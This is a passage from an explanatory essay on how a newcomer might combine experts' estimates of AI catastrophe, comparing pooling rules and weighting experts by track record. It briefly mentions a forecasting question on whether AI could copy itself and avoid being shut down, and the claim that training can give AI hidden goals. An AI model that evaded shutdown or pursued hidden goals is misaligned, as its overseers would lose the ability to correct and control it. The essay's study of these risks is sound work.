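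### Tests on questions with known answers

Researchers can compare the rules on past questions whose outcomes are known. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) did this in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, using estimates from more than 1,300 forecasters on 69 geopolitical questions. Averaging the odds gave better Brier scores than averaging the probabilities or taking the median, and extremizing the averaged odds improved them further.

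The simple rules ranked in the same order in an analysis of about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions on the forecasting website Metaculus. A typical question had 78 forecasters. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

| Rule | Equal weights | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
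| Averaging odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |

Averaging the odds did best in both columns, but the weights mattered more than the rule. With more weight on recent forecasts, even the worst rule (0.122) beat the best rule with equal weights (0.130).

Averaging the odds may have scored better partly because it usually gives more extreme results than averaging the probabilities, which helps when forecasters are underconfident. Metaculus forecasters clearly were before 2020, and much less so afterwards. The gap had narrowed on the 330 most recent questions in a later version of the analysis, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily. Averaged probabilities scored 0.094, the median 0.091 and averaged odds 0.090. If the forecasters had been overconfident, the order might well have been different.

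Some tests suggest that correcting the individual forecasts helps more than choosing a rule. Turner et al. (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, adjusted each person's estimates for overconfidence or underconfidence and then averaged the log-odds. This improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) reports that the median of 30 tournament forecasts generally did better than their mean. Selecting forecasts by the quality of their written explanations was less likely to improve on the median than on the mean, presumably because most bad forecasts already have little effect on the median.

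Many recent tests use AI forecasters, which can answer thousands of questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) combined ten forecasts per question from one AI system. This improved the Brier score from 0.1182 for a single forecast to 0.1140 with the mean, 0.1142 with the trimmed mean and 0.1138 with the median. Combining the forecasts helped about ten times as much as choosing the best of the three rules rather than the worst.

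*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) favours averaging the log-odds, and acknowledges that its grounds for this are only empirical. One reason it gives is that runs of an AI system sometimes fail and return an uninformative answer. If four runs return 95% and a failed one returns 50%, averaging the probabilities gives 86%, while averaging the log-odds gives 91%.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,121 pairs of AI forecasters to see whether two weaker models could together match the best model in their comparison group. With equal weights, 6.2% of pairs succeeded by averaging their probabilities and 4.6% by averaging their odds. Learning the weights from earlier results raised these shares to 28.1% and 7.5%. The learned weights didn't have to sum to 1, so they could also correct forecasts that ran too high or too low. *Wisdom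 of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) also found that methods that used 160 older questions to learn how to combine 15 models beat the mean, the median and the average of the odds on 94 newer questions.

In the example panel, a modest change in how much you trust E can affect the result as much as the choice of rule. If E's weight rises from 20% to 31.7% and the other four experts share the rest equally, averaging the odds gives 25.8%, the same result as averaging the probabilities with equal weights.

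### Applying the tests to extinction

The newcomer can't learn weights the way these researchers did, because nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions. Lohn (2026) notes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that there is little empirical evidence behind estimates of AI catastrophe. The comparisons between unweighted rules also apply poorly to these estimates.

One reason is that the tests contain few disagreements as extreme as the one about AI. The Metaculus analysis covered only forecasts from 1% to 99%, so no individual could shift an average of log-odds as much as Yampolskiy's figures do. When most estimates are between 10% and 90%, averaging the probabilities and averaging the odds usually give results within about three percentage points of each other. Tests on such questions can't show which method to use when the gap is much larger.

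Test questions also tend to be about events that could easily go either way. Of the 208 statements in Douven's main set, 107 were true. A rule that does well on these may do badly on rare events, and the Brier score would hardly show it. If the event doesn't happen, someone who said 1% scores only 0.0001 worse than someone who said 0.1%.

Finally, a rule that is slightly more accurate overall across 850 questions can still be less accurate on many of them, so its advantage is only weak evidence about which rule to use for a single question such as extinction. The newcomer doesn't know whether extinction resembles the questions on which the better rule won.

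### How the newcomer scores errors

For a single question, the pooling rule with the best mathematical guarantee depends on how we measure error. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, compare pooled forecasts with the forecast of one expert picked at random, with chances equal to the weights. They identify the pooled forecast that guarantees the largest improvement over this baseline, whatever the outcome. If the penalty is the squared error, as in the Brier score, that forecast comes from averaging the probabilities. If the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, it comes from averaging the odds.

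This table shows how much each rule improves on picking an expert at random from the example panel. A negative number means the rule does worse.

| Rule | Squared error, no catastrophe | Squared error, catastrophe | Logarithmic, no catastrophe | Logarithmic, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities (25.8%) | 0.124 | 0.124 | 0.37 | 1.06 |
| Averaging odds (14.9%) | 0.168 | −0.049 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
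| Median (10%) | 0.181 | −0.135 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

The rule that matches the score improves on a random pick by the same amount whether or not there is a catastrophe, and no other forecast has a better worst case. With squared errors, averaging the odds would beat a random pick if there were no catastrophe but do worse than one if there were. Under either score, the median is the best of the three rules if there is no catastrophe and the worst if there is one.

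Neyman and Roughgarden call the choice of score a value judgement. The logarithmic score treats 1% and 0.1% as very different, while the squared error treats them as nearly the same. A newcomer deciding whether to keep saving for old age would act the same at either probability, which favours the squared error. An insurer pricing the risk would care about the tenfold difference, so the logarithmic score fits that case better.

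The guarantee covers only the worst case, and it doesn't mean that averaging the probabilities will usually get the better Brier score. On the Metaculus questions, averaging the odds did better under both kinds of score.

### Different evidence or different pictures of the world

Since neither the tests nor the guarantee settles which rule to use, the newcomer needs to consider why the experts disagree. A common rule of thumb is to average the odds if the experts have different evidence and each has weighed everything they know. If the experts instead start from conflicting views of the world, only one of which is right, the newcomer should average the probabilities.

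Neyman and Roughgarden support averaging the odds in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, using an example similar to the earlier one of the insider and the outsider. If two calibrated experts say 0.1% and 50%, averaging the odds gives about 3%, which reflects the first expert's strong evidence better than the 25% from averaging the probabilities.

Even when experts hold different evidence, averaging the odds is only a compromise, because independent evidence would justify a more extreme answer. Tammet and colleagues show that averaging the odds is exactly right for two experts who both started at 50% and have independent evidence, if each reports log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies. The experts' overconfidence then offsets the averaging, which would otherwise give too moderate an answer.

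Any average can fail badly when people have private evidence. In one card game, three players each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each says that the third has a 50% chance of winning. Either of them would have said 0% if they had the king, so the third player must have it and is certain to win. The two averages and the median all give 50%. To get the right answer, you need to know how the players arrived at their numbers.

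The rival-pictures case is like a coin flip that decides whether you play a game with a 1% or a 49% chance of winning. Your overall chance is 25%, the average of the two probabilities. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, which would lead you to refuse a bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose, although you would gain $5 on average by accepting.

When experts' views conflict, the safest approach is to work out the quantity you care about under each view and then average the results. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of extinction at 5%, another puts it at 0.01%, and you think each equally likely to be right. Humanity's chance of surviving 30 years is 21% on the first view and 99.7% on the second, which averages to about 61%. If you averaged the yearly risks first, you would get only 47%, because you would be ignoring that each year without extinction makes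 the second expert more likely to be right.

### What eight weeks of argument changed

The study by Rosenberg and colleagues offers some evidence about which kind of disagreement this is. If the two sides differ mainly because they have different evidence, sharing it should bring their estimates closer together. Over eight weeks of reading and debate, the worried group's median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. In log-odds, the gap shrank from 5.8 to 5.3. Some of this small change had other causes, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk.

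Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The two groups also largely agree that powerful AI is coming. The skeptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. But when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450.

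Participants also looked for questions whose answers would settle part of the argument by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average.

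The groups did differ in their starting assumptions. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes participants in the larger 2022 tournament as similarly reluctant to change their minds, even after four months of discussion.

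The disagreement looks more like a clash of worldviews than a shortage of shared evidence, but the case isn't conclusive. The researchers chose people who disagreed, and stubborn people would also fail to converge. A worldview may itself come from evidence that is hard to put into words, such as years of watching dramatic predictions fail, or of watching AI systems do what skeptics thought impossible. The Forecasting Research Institute would also still like to know whether the two groups differ over long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If the worried group trusts such arguments only about AI, the two groups differ over something narrower than a worldview.

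The interpretation greatly affects the result. With equal weight on the two groups' final medians, averaging the probabilities gives 10%, while averaging the odds gives 1.7%. Someone who thinks each group is equally likely to be right should say 10%.

A newcomer can also use both averages, first averaging the odds within each camp of experts who share a picture of the world, then averaging the probabilities across camps. This makes sense because experts in the same camp may still have different evidence. On the example panel, if A to D form one camp, averaging their odds gives 5.1%. Giving that camp four fifths of the weight and E one fifth produces 23.1%. The newcomer has to decide who belongs to which camp, which is hard when an expert's estimate falls in the middle.

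### A headline figure that depended on the rule

Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* argued for a low estimate of AI risk, and its headline result depended on the choice between the averages. Bates entered it in a contest in which the Future Fund, a charitable funder, invited challenges to its views on AI. Bates split the route to catastrophe from out-of-control AI into steps, such as whether safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones, collected people's probabilities for each step, and combined them into a large set of synthetic forecasts. Averaging the odds of these forecasts gave the headline figure of 1.6%. Averaging their probabilities gives 9.65%, six times as much.

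The choice of average matters more when an estimate multiplies several uncertain steps together. Suppose people put the chance of one step at 0.1%, 1% or 10%, equally often. Averaging the probabilities gives 3.7%, about 3.6 times the result from taking the geometric mean of the odds. With two such steps, and every combination of answers equally likely, the ratio is nearly 14.

Bates argues that means are misleading when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and prefers to stress that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. That can be true while the overall risk is much higher. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 99.1%, we very probably live in a low-risk world, but our overall chance of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 99.1% = 10%, whereas a weighted geometric mean of the odds gives 0.3%.

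The 9.65% figure is the better summary if the synthetic forecasts represent different worlds we might be in, while 1.6% is easier to defend if they represent the opinions of people with different evidence. The forecasts are a bit of both, since each one combines answers from several people into a view that perhaps nobody holds. Both figures assume that the list of steps is right, and would be higher if it left out a route to catastrophe.

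### Reporting the gap

The newcomer should calculate all three figures and report the range. For the example panel, that would be "10% to 26%, depending on the rule". If they want to lead with one figure, they should choose the rule that suits the kind of disagreement they face, preferably before seeing the results. For the AI debate, the average of the probabilities is the strongest candidate, because the main camps seem to hold competing views of how the world works.

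When the three figures are close, the choice of rule hardly matters. When they are far apart, the newcomer can leave out one expert at a time to see whose estimate is causing the gap. Without E, the example panel's average of the odds is 5.1%, its median is 6.5% and its average of the probabilities is 8.5%. The gap shrinks from 16 points to about three, so most of the disagreement over rules is about whether E deserves a fifth of the weight.

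## Weighting experts by track record

The gap between the pooling rules on the example panel comes mostly from expert E, so the newcomer needs a way to decide how much weight to give E. One option is to look at how accurate the experts' earlier predictions were. Many people who estimate the risk have also made predictions that can now be checked, including predictions about how capable AI would be by this point.

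### Turning a record into a weight

To update the weights, multiply each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to what actually happened, then divide by the total so that the weights sum to 1 again. If expert *i* had the weight *w*ᵢ and gave the outcome a probability of *L*ᵢ, the new weight is

*w*ᵢ*L*ᵢ / (*w*₁*L*₁ + *w*₂*L*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*L*ₙ).

The same procedure gave the pessimist four fifths of the weight in the earlier example of an AI that escapes its developers' control. It applies Bayes' rule to the question of which expert is right, so, like averaging probabilities, it makes most sense if one of them is right.

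A public disagreement from early 2022 illustrates the rule. Yudkowsky gave a more than 16% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano gave 8% and offered Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit if it happened, which would double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. The rule also doubles Yudkowsky's relative weight, because 16% is twice 8%, so if the two started with equal weights, Yudkowsky would now have 67% and Christiano 33%.

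If no AI had won gold, the weights would have moved only to 52/48 in Christiano's favour. A commenter on the post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* got nearly the same answer by imagining that the two men had bet play money. An expert who expects dramatic change therefore loses a little weight each time it doesn't happen and gains a lot when it does.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a more formal method for expert panels, which risk analysts have used on subjects such as volcanoes and nuclear accidents. The experts answer both the real questions and test questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn, giving a range for each quantity. The analyst then scores each expert on calibration, which here means how often the true values fall where the expert said they would, and on how narrow the ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores,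 and it drops to zero if the calibration is bad enough. Overconfidence lowers the weight sharply. If only 10 of 20 answers fall inside an expert's 90% ranges, the calibration score is very low, because a calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 140,000 tries.

Cooke and his collaborators have found that these performance weights usually did better than equal weights across dozens of past panels. The advantage is smaller on questions that weren't used to set the weights, and some critics doubt that much of it remains on those questions.

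Weighting experts by track record relies on forecasting skill lasting over time. Skill seems to last on ordinary questions, since AI Impacts reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next. The questions used to test experts also have to resemble the one they are being asked to forecast, which is much harder to achieve when that question is about human extinction.

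### The 2022 tournament after three years

The 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and experts estimated existential risks is the closest thing to a set of test questions. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores. Four of the outcomes concerned AI. Three were scores on standard tests of language models (MATH for competition mathematics, MMLU for exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY for reading comprehension), and the fourth was the Olympiad gold medal. These are the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes.

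| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, but the superforecasters were further off every time. If the newcomer starts with equal weights and counts only the Olympiad forecast, the superforecasters' new weight is 2.3/(2.3 + 8.6), or 21%, and the experts' is 79%.

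That is a large shift to base on one contest. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes how much the result depended on luck. The AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and those five happened to be no harder than problems AI could already solve. If the contest had included one more very hard problem in place of one of those five, AI might not have won gold that summer, and the rule would then have moved the weights to 52/48 in favour of the superforecasters.

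Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes is correct only if the outcomes are independent, and they clearly aren't, since general improvements in language models lie behind all of them. The multiplication gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, which leaves the superforecasters with 1.5% of the weight. To see how dependence affects the result, suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance and another a 25% chance to a burst of progress that would bring all four results, and both think none of them would happen without it. The four results are then one event, so the right ratio is 2.5, but multiplying as if they were separate gives 2.5⁴, or 39.

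If the tournament's four outcomes also count as a single surprise, a reasonable ratio is the geometric mean of their four ratios, about 2.8. The true figure is between 2.8 and 65, probably closer to 2.8. The table shows how each choice of ratio changes the average of the two groups' medians for extinction by 2100, which were 0.38% and 3%. The last column applies the same ratio to the example panel, as if E had outpredicted each of the other four experts by that much.

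| Evidence counted | Ratio | Tournament average | Example panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7% | 25.8% |
| Olympiad only | 3.7 | 2.4% | 50.3% |
| All four, as one surprise | 2.8 | 2.3% | 44.4% |
| All four, as independent | 65 | 3.0% | 90.0% |

In the tournament, even an overwhelming victory for the experts would barely change the estimate in absolute terms, because the experts said only 3%. On the example panel, the same evidence could raise the newcomer's estimate from 26% to 90%, the figure the first headline left them with. A track record can therefore justify a very high estimate in principle, but anyone making that case would have to show that E's successes were independent of one another and relevant to extinction.

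Strictly, the new weights should apply to the estimates people hold after seeing the results. The two medians date from 2022, and members of both groups may well have changed their minds about AI since.

Across all 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. In both AI and green technology, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. If specialists generally expect their field to move fast, they will look insightful in any field where progress happens to be fast.

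Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't occur or quantities that move slowly. Someone who habitually predicts little change would score well on such questions, and would also tend to give a low probability of extinction, even if they knew nothing about AI.

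The institute also tested whether more accurate forecasters see long-run risks differently. It split participants into quarters by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, so these results don't help a newcomer decide whether to give more weight to the worried forecasters or the calm ones. The evidence is weaker for AI specifically, because few of the 38 questions were about AI.

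Research on older predictions suggests that expertise can improve long-range forecasts, but not on every subject. *Long range subjective probability* examines 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts of world politics that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997. The specialists did better on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. Nobody knows whether forecasting AI catastrophe is more like forecasting nuclear proliferation or border changes.

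### Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky's estimate, over 95%, is among the closest to E of any famous expert's. People argued at length about his record in June 2022, after he published an essay in which he wrote that humanity would almost certainly lose to AI and should aim to "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, worried that the essay was frightening people, especially newcomers, mainly because Yudkowsky had written it. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Garfinkel argued that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought for a long time about AI risk.

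The case rests on six examples, including these three. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001, he thought his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a few programmers with little computing power to find a key insight and build an AI that would rewrite itself and transform the world very quickly. Progress since then has needed enormous amounts of computing power and data.

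Two more examples are arguments for AI risk that Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky trusted too much. The last is that, as far as Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky had not publicly taken these mistakes into account. Garfinkel doesn't dismiss the danger. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, in percent.

He labelled the examples "cherry-picked" himself, and critics seized on this. To see why it matters, suppose someone makes 20 predictions, each with 90% confidence, and gets 18 right, which is perfect calibration. A rival says 50% every time. If we see only the two misses, the rule favours the rival by 25 to 1. On the full record, it favours the first person by about 1,600 to 1. We can't turn a list of mistakes into a weight unless we also know about the successes.

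Critics also pointed out that Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the first two predictions, that he called the 2001 date a guess, and that on his website he disowns everything he wrote up to that year. Garfinkel replied that Yudkowsky, in writing about his early mistakes, had mainly explained why he was slow to worry about AI and had not addressed these failed predictions. Garfinkel also thought the nanotechnology case was unusually relevant, because it was another confident forecast of doom from a new technology and Yudkowsky had organised his working life around it.

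The later examples have a different problem, because some AI safety researchers still think that progress may become sudden and that the disputed arguments are sound. Anyone who counts these views as errors has already taken a side in the debate that the weights were supposed to help settle.

The alignment researcher Richard Ngo raised a deeper objection, that working on new problems leads to a mixed record. People who make few bold claims have few mistakes for others to point to, and they may have avoided mistakes by repeating what everyone else thinks. Yudkowsky worked out many of the arguments about AI risk before almost anyone else took them seriously, and much of the community around him later moved toward his views. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. He proposed correcting for this and then giving the corrected view a lot of weight, perhaps by halving Yudkowsky's confidence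 in his main claims and giving the result a weight of about 30%.

Garfinkel answered that being an original thinker doesn't make someone a reliable source of probabilities. For example, the first person to take seriously the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it's true. Pioneers have thought about their subject for longer, but they may be attached to their theories, and they may have been early because they were too confident.

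Ngo's priorities make sense for a researcher choosing which ideas to explore, because the exact probability may not matter much for that choice. Another participant, Rohin Shah, replied that the probability matters a great deal for some decisions. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing extinction from a pandemic makes a difference in only one future in 10,000, but at 50% it could matter in half of them. The frightened newcomer is asking for a probability, so Garfinkel's distinction applies to them.

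The two proposals give similar results for the example panel. If E gets the same weight as everyone else, the average is 25.8%. If we halve E's 95% to 47.5%, give it a weight of 30% and divide the rest equally, the average is 20.2%. The person who wanted Yudkowsky to have more influence gets the lower average because he discounts the 95%.

Garfinkel later wrote that he should have either dropped his conclusion about deference or defended it more fully, since the post didn't explain how to weigh Yudkowsky's mistakes against his early insights. He also regretted not saying that he had used the first examples that came to mind, and said he might remove one of the disputed arguments. But he still thought Yudkowsky was biased towards dramatic, overconfident predictions.

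The Olympiad result came three years after this exchange and counts in Yudkowsky's favour, at least compared with Christiano. Without a full list of Yudkowsky's predictions and the probabilities he attached to them, nobody can calculate how much weight his record justifies. Giving him the same weight as other specialists seems a fair default.

### Who expected fast progress

People who expected a lot from AI have recently forecast its progress more accurately than those who expected less. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A reader who assumed that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done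 well.

Todd himself underestimated how fast AI would progress. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more than most people on the LEAP panel expected, but the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. Over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

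Forecasters have erred in both directions. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025, overestimated the pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace their scenario had predicted, and they raised this estimate to about 75% in July. Some groups of forecasters were also fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, while the actual score was 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 62% and AI scored 82%.

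Todd mostly compares single figures with results, so his scores show who was closer but don't supply the probabilities required for the reweighting rule. He also chose a period in which AI progress sped up, and people who always expect rapid progress look good in any such period. Suppose an enthusiast gives a 30% chance to some AI breakthrough in every five-year period, while a skeptic gives 5%. Five periods pass without one, then it arrives in the sixth. Someone who learned about AI in 2026 will have seen mostly the last period, and judged on that period alone, the enthusiast deserves six times the skeptic's weight. Over all six periods, the enthusiast deserves only 1.3 times the skeptic's weight, because the skeptic's forecasts were better by a combined factor of 4.6 over the five periods without a breakthrough.

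Even with these reservations, the evidence that superforecasters underestimate AI progress is strong. They did so in both the tournament and Todd's comparison, on questions that different people set in different years. The newcomer therefore has good reason to give experts more weight than superforecasters on how capable AI will be.

### From speed to danger

An expert who was right about the speed of AI progress can still be wrong about catastrophe. The worried participants and skeptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues agreed that powerful AI was very likely this century but disagreed about how dangerous it would be. Company leaders did well in Todd's comparison, but their estimates of the risk range from Altman's "above 0%" to Amodei's 25%. Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by now. Even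 AI's nearer consequences have been harder to infer from its test scores than one might think.

A newcomer can separate the two questions by asking how dangerous each expert thinks AI would be if progress turned out to be fast.

| | Chance of fast progress | Risk if fast | Risk if slow | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 80% | 50% | 10% | 42% |
| Optimist | 20% | 5% | 1% | 1.8% |

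With equal weights, the average risk is 21.9%. If progress then turns out to be fast, the pessimist's estimate rises to 50% and the optimist's to 5%. If the newcomer applies the reweighting rule in full, the pessimist gets 80% of the weight and the optimist 20%, and the average is 41%. If they decide that predicting speed well is no evidence of understanding the danger, they keep the weights equal and get 27.5%.

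The estimate rises in both cases because both experts think fast progress is riskier. The remaining 13.5 points depend on how much the pessimist's correct forecast of fast progress should count as evidence about catastrophe. It could deserve some weight, because someone who dismissed rapid progress on the grounds that the world usually changes slowly may be dismissing catastrophe for the same reason, and that reasoning has just failed once. But the pessimist may have foreseen the speed by extending lines on a graph, which doesn't show whether people can control the result. The lower figure is the better starting point unless an expert's reasons for their beliefs about speed and catastrophe are clearly connected.

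More evidence will arrive in 2030, when the next large group of tournament questions resolves. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities, exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would multiply the experts' relative weight by nine, while a no would lower it by about 8%. Either result would mainly test how well each group predicted the speed of AI progress.

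### AI forecasters

AI systems now have forecasting records too. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The benchmark takes its questions from regularly updated data, such as share prices, and from prediction websites.

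Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result, disputed this within weeks. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams that discuss and update their forecasts. The institute acknowledges the age of the human data and planned to collect new forecasts in the autumn. Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy the market. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. The superforecasters' overall score also depends heavily on a small number of questions. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's scoring, their results on 57 market questions count as much as their results on 521 data questions.

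The gap has continued to close since then. Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. The newcomer can reasonably trust AI forecasters as much as superforecasters about next year's election.

Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) cautions that there is much less evidence about how AI forecasting systems handle long-term, society-wide and truly strange events, and human extinction would be one. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year before Alexander's November article, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and many estimates of AI risk are conditional on how fast AI progresses. The systems also tend to underestimate AI, as superforecasters do. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance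 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year at only 5%.

The argument for giving AI forecasters some weight is that they can answer thousands of questions at little expense, and so build long records on events closer to catastrophe, such as smaller AI disasters or new safety laws. Until then, their success on ordinary questions supports about as much weight as a newcomer would give superforecasters, for the same reason. That success doesn't justify treating their answers as more objective because they come from a machine.

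People who decide how far to trust such forecasts only after seeing them may reject the ones that challenge their views. Alexander used two AI forecasting systems to estimate how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with checks on data centres to enforce it. The estimates were 1% and 2.2%. His political allies had put much of their money and energy into such a treaty, and he concluded that the question was probably outside what the systems were good at. He may well be right, but he admitted that he had rejected the systems' forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his view of the world.

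## Weighting by independence and other outward signs

A good record on the speed of AI progress is weak evidence of good judgement about catastrophe, so the newcomer needs other ways to tell experts apart. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that can give someone who can't judge a subject good reason to trust one expert over another: how the experts argue, how many others agree with them, what credentials they hold, what interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right before. He thinks the track record may be the most useful, but nobody has one for predicting extinction. The newcomer can research the other four online, though each can mislead.

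### How the experts argue

Most of the premises in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric: only a specialist can tell whether they are true. One example is the claim that training can give an AI system hidden goals. A novice can check some other premises, such as whether an author has quoted an opponent accurately, but can rarely verify a whole argument. They can still watch how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves most of them unanswered, the first probably knows more, even if the novice can't tell whether the answers are right. Goldman puts much less trust in quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can give those too.

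In the AI debate, this kind of evidence favours whoever has had the most practice arguing. Someone who has argued about AI risk for twenty years has an answer ready for nearly every objection, while an economist who has thought about it for an afternoon doesn't, but may still be right. Silence is also hard to interpret, since an expert who finds a claim absurd may not bother to reply. The arguments also come in layers, as Gowers describes, so a newcomer may think one side has the last word only because they read its reply last.

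A non-specialist can more safely check the things that need no expertise, such as whether an author describes the other side fairly and reports published tests correctly. These checks can expose a careless author, but they probably won't favour either camp, because the worried participants and the skeptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues could all summarise the opposing case well.

Newcomers who choose experts because their arguments sound sensible are also relying on judgement they lack. Someone frightened by the 99.9% headline will tend to find pessimists sensible, learn from them what a sensible argument looks like, and then find the next pessimist even more convincing. Someone who started with LeCun could come to favour optimists in the same way.

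### Credentials

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts. A university awards a doctorate when established experts judge that the candidate has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental, so the doctorate is only as reliable as their field. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health profession had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise.

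Degrees and prizes are easy to look up, but people with the highest ones disagree about the risk. Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, and Hinton's estimate of the risk is at least a thousand times LeCun's. The award shows that both understand how to build neural networks, but no university tests people on how a society might lose control of its machines.

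Weighting by credentials can also undervalue people who work on a subject before universities teach it. Yudkowsky has no degree, yet many researchers with doctorates now use arguments that he was among the first to develop. Credentials are most useful for judging technical claims, such as claims about what current systems can do. For estimates of catastrophe, they are a reason to listen to someone, but not to give a prizewinner's estimate several times the weight of another specialist's.

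### How many experts agree

Suppose eight experts say that superintelligent AI would be very hard to control and two say it wouldn't. Goldman argues that the larger number isn't enough reason to side with the eight. He gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once we have taken the guru's opinion into account, the followers' opinions add no evidence, however many followers there are.

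Bayes' rule shows why. When expert X endorses a claim, the newcomer should multiply the odds of the claim by

P(X endorses it, if true) / P(X endorses it, if false).

When expert Y then agrees, the newcomer should multiply the odds again by

P(Y agrees with X, if true) / P(Y agrees with X, if false).

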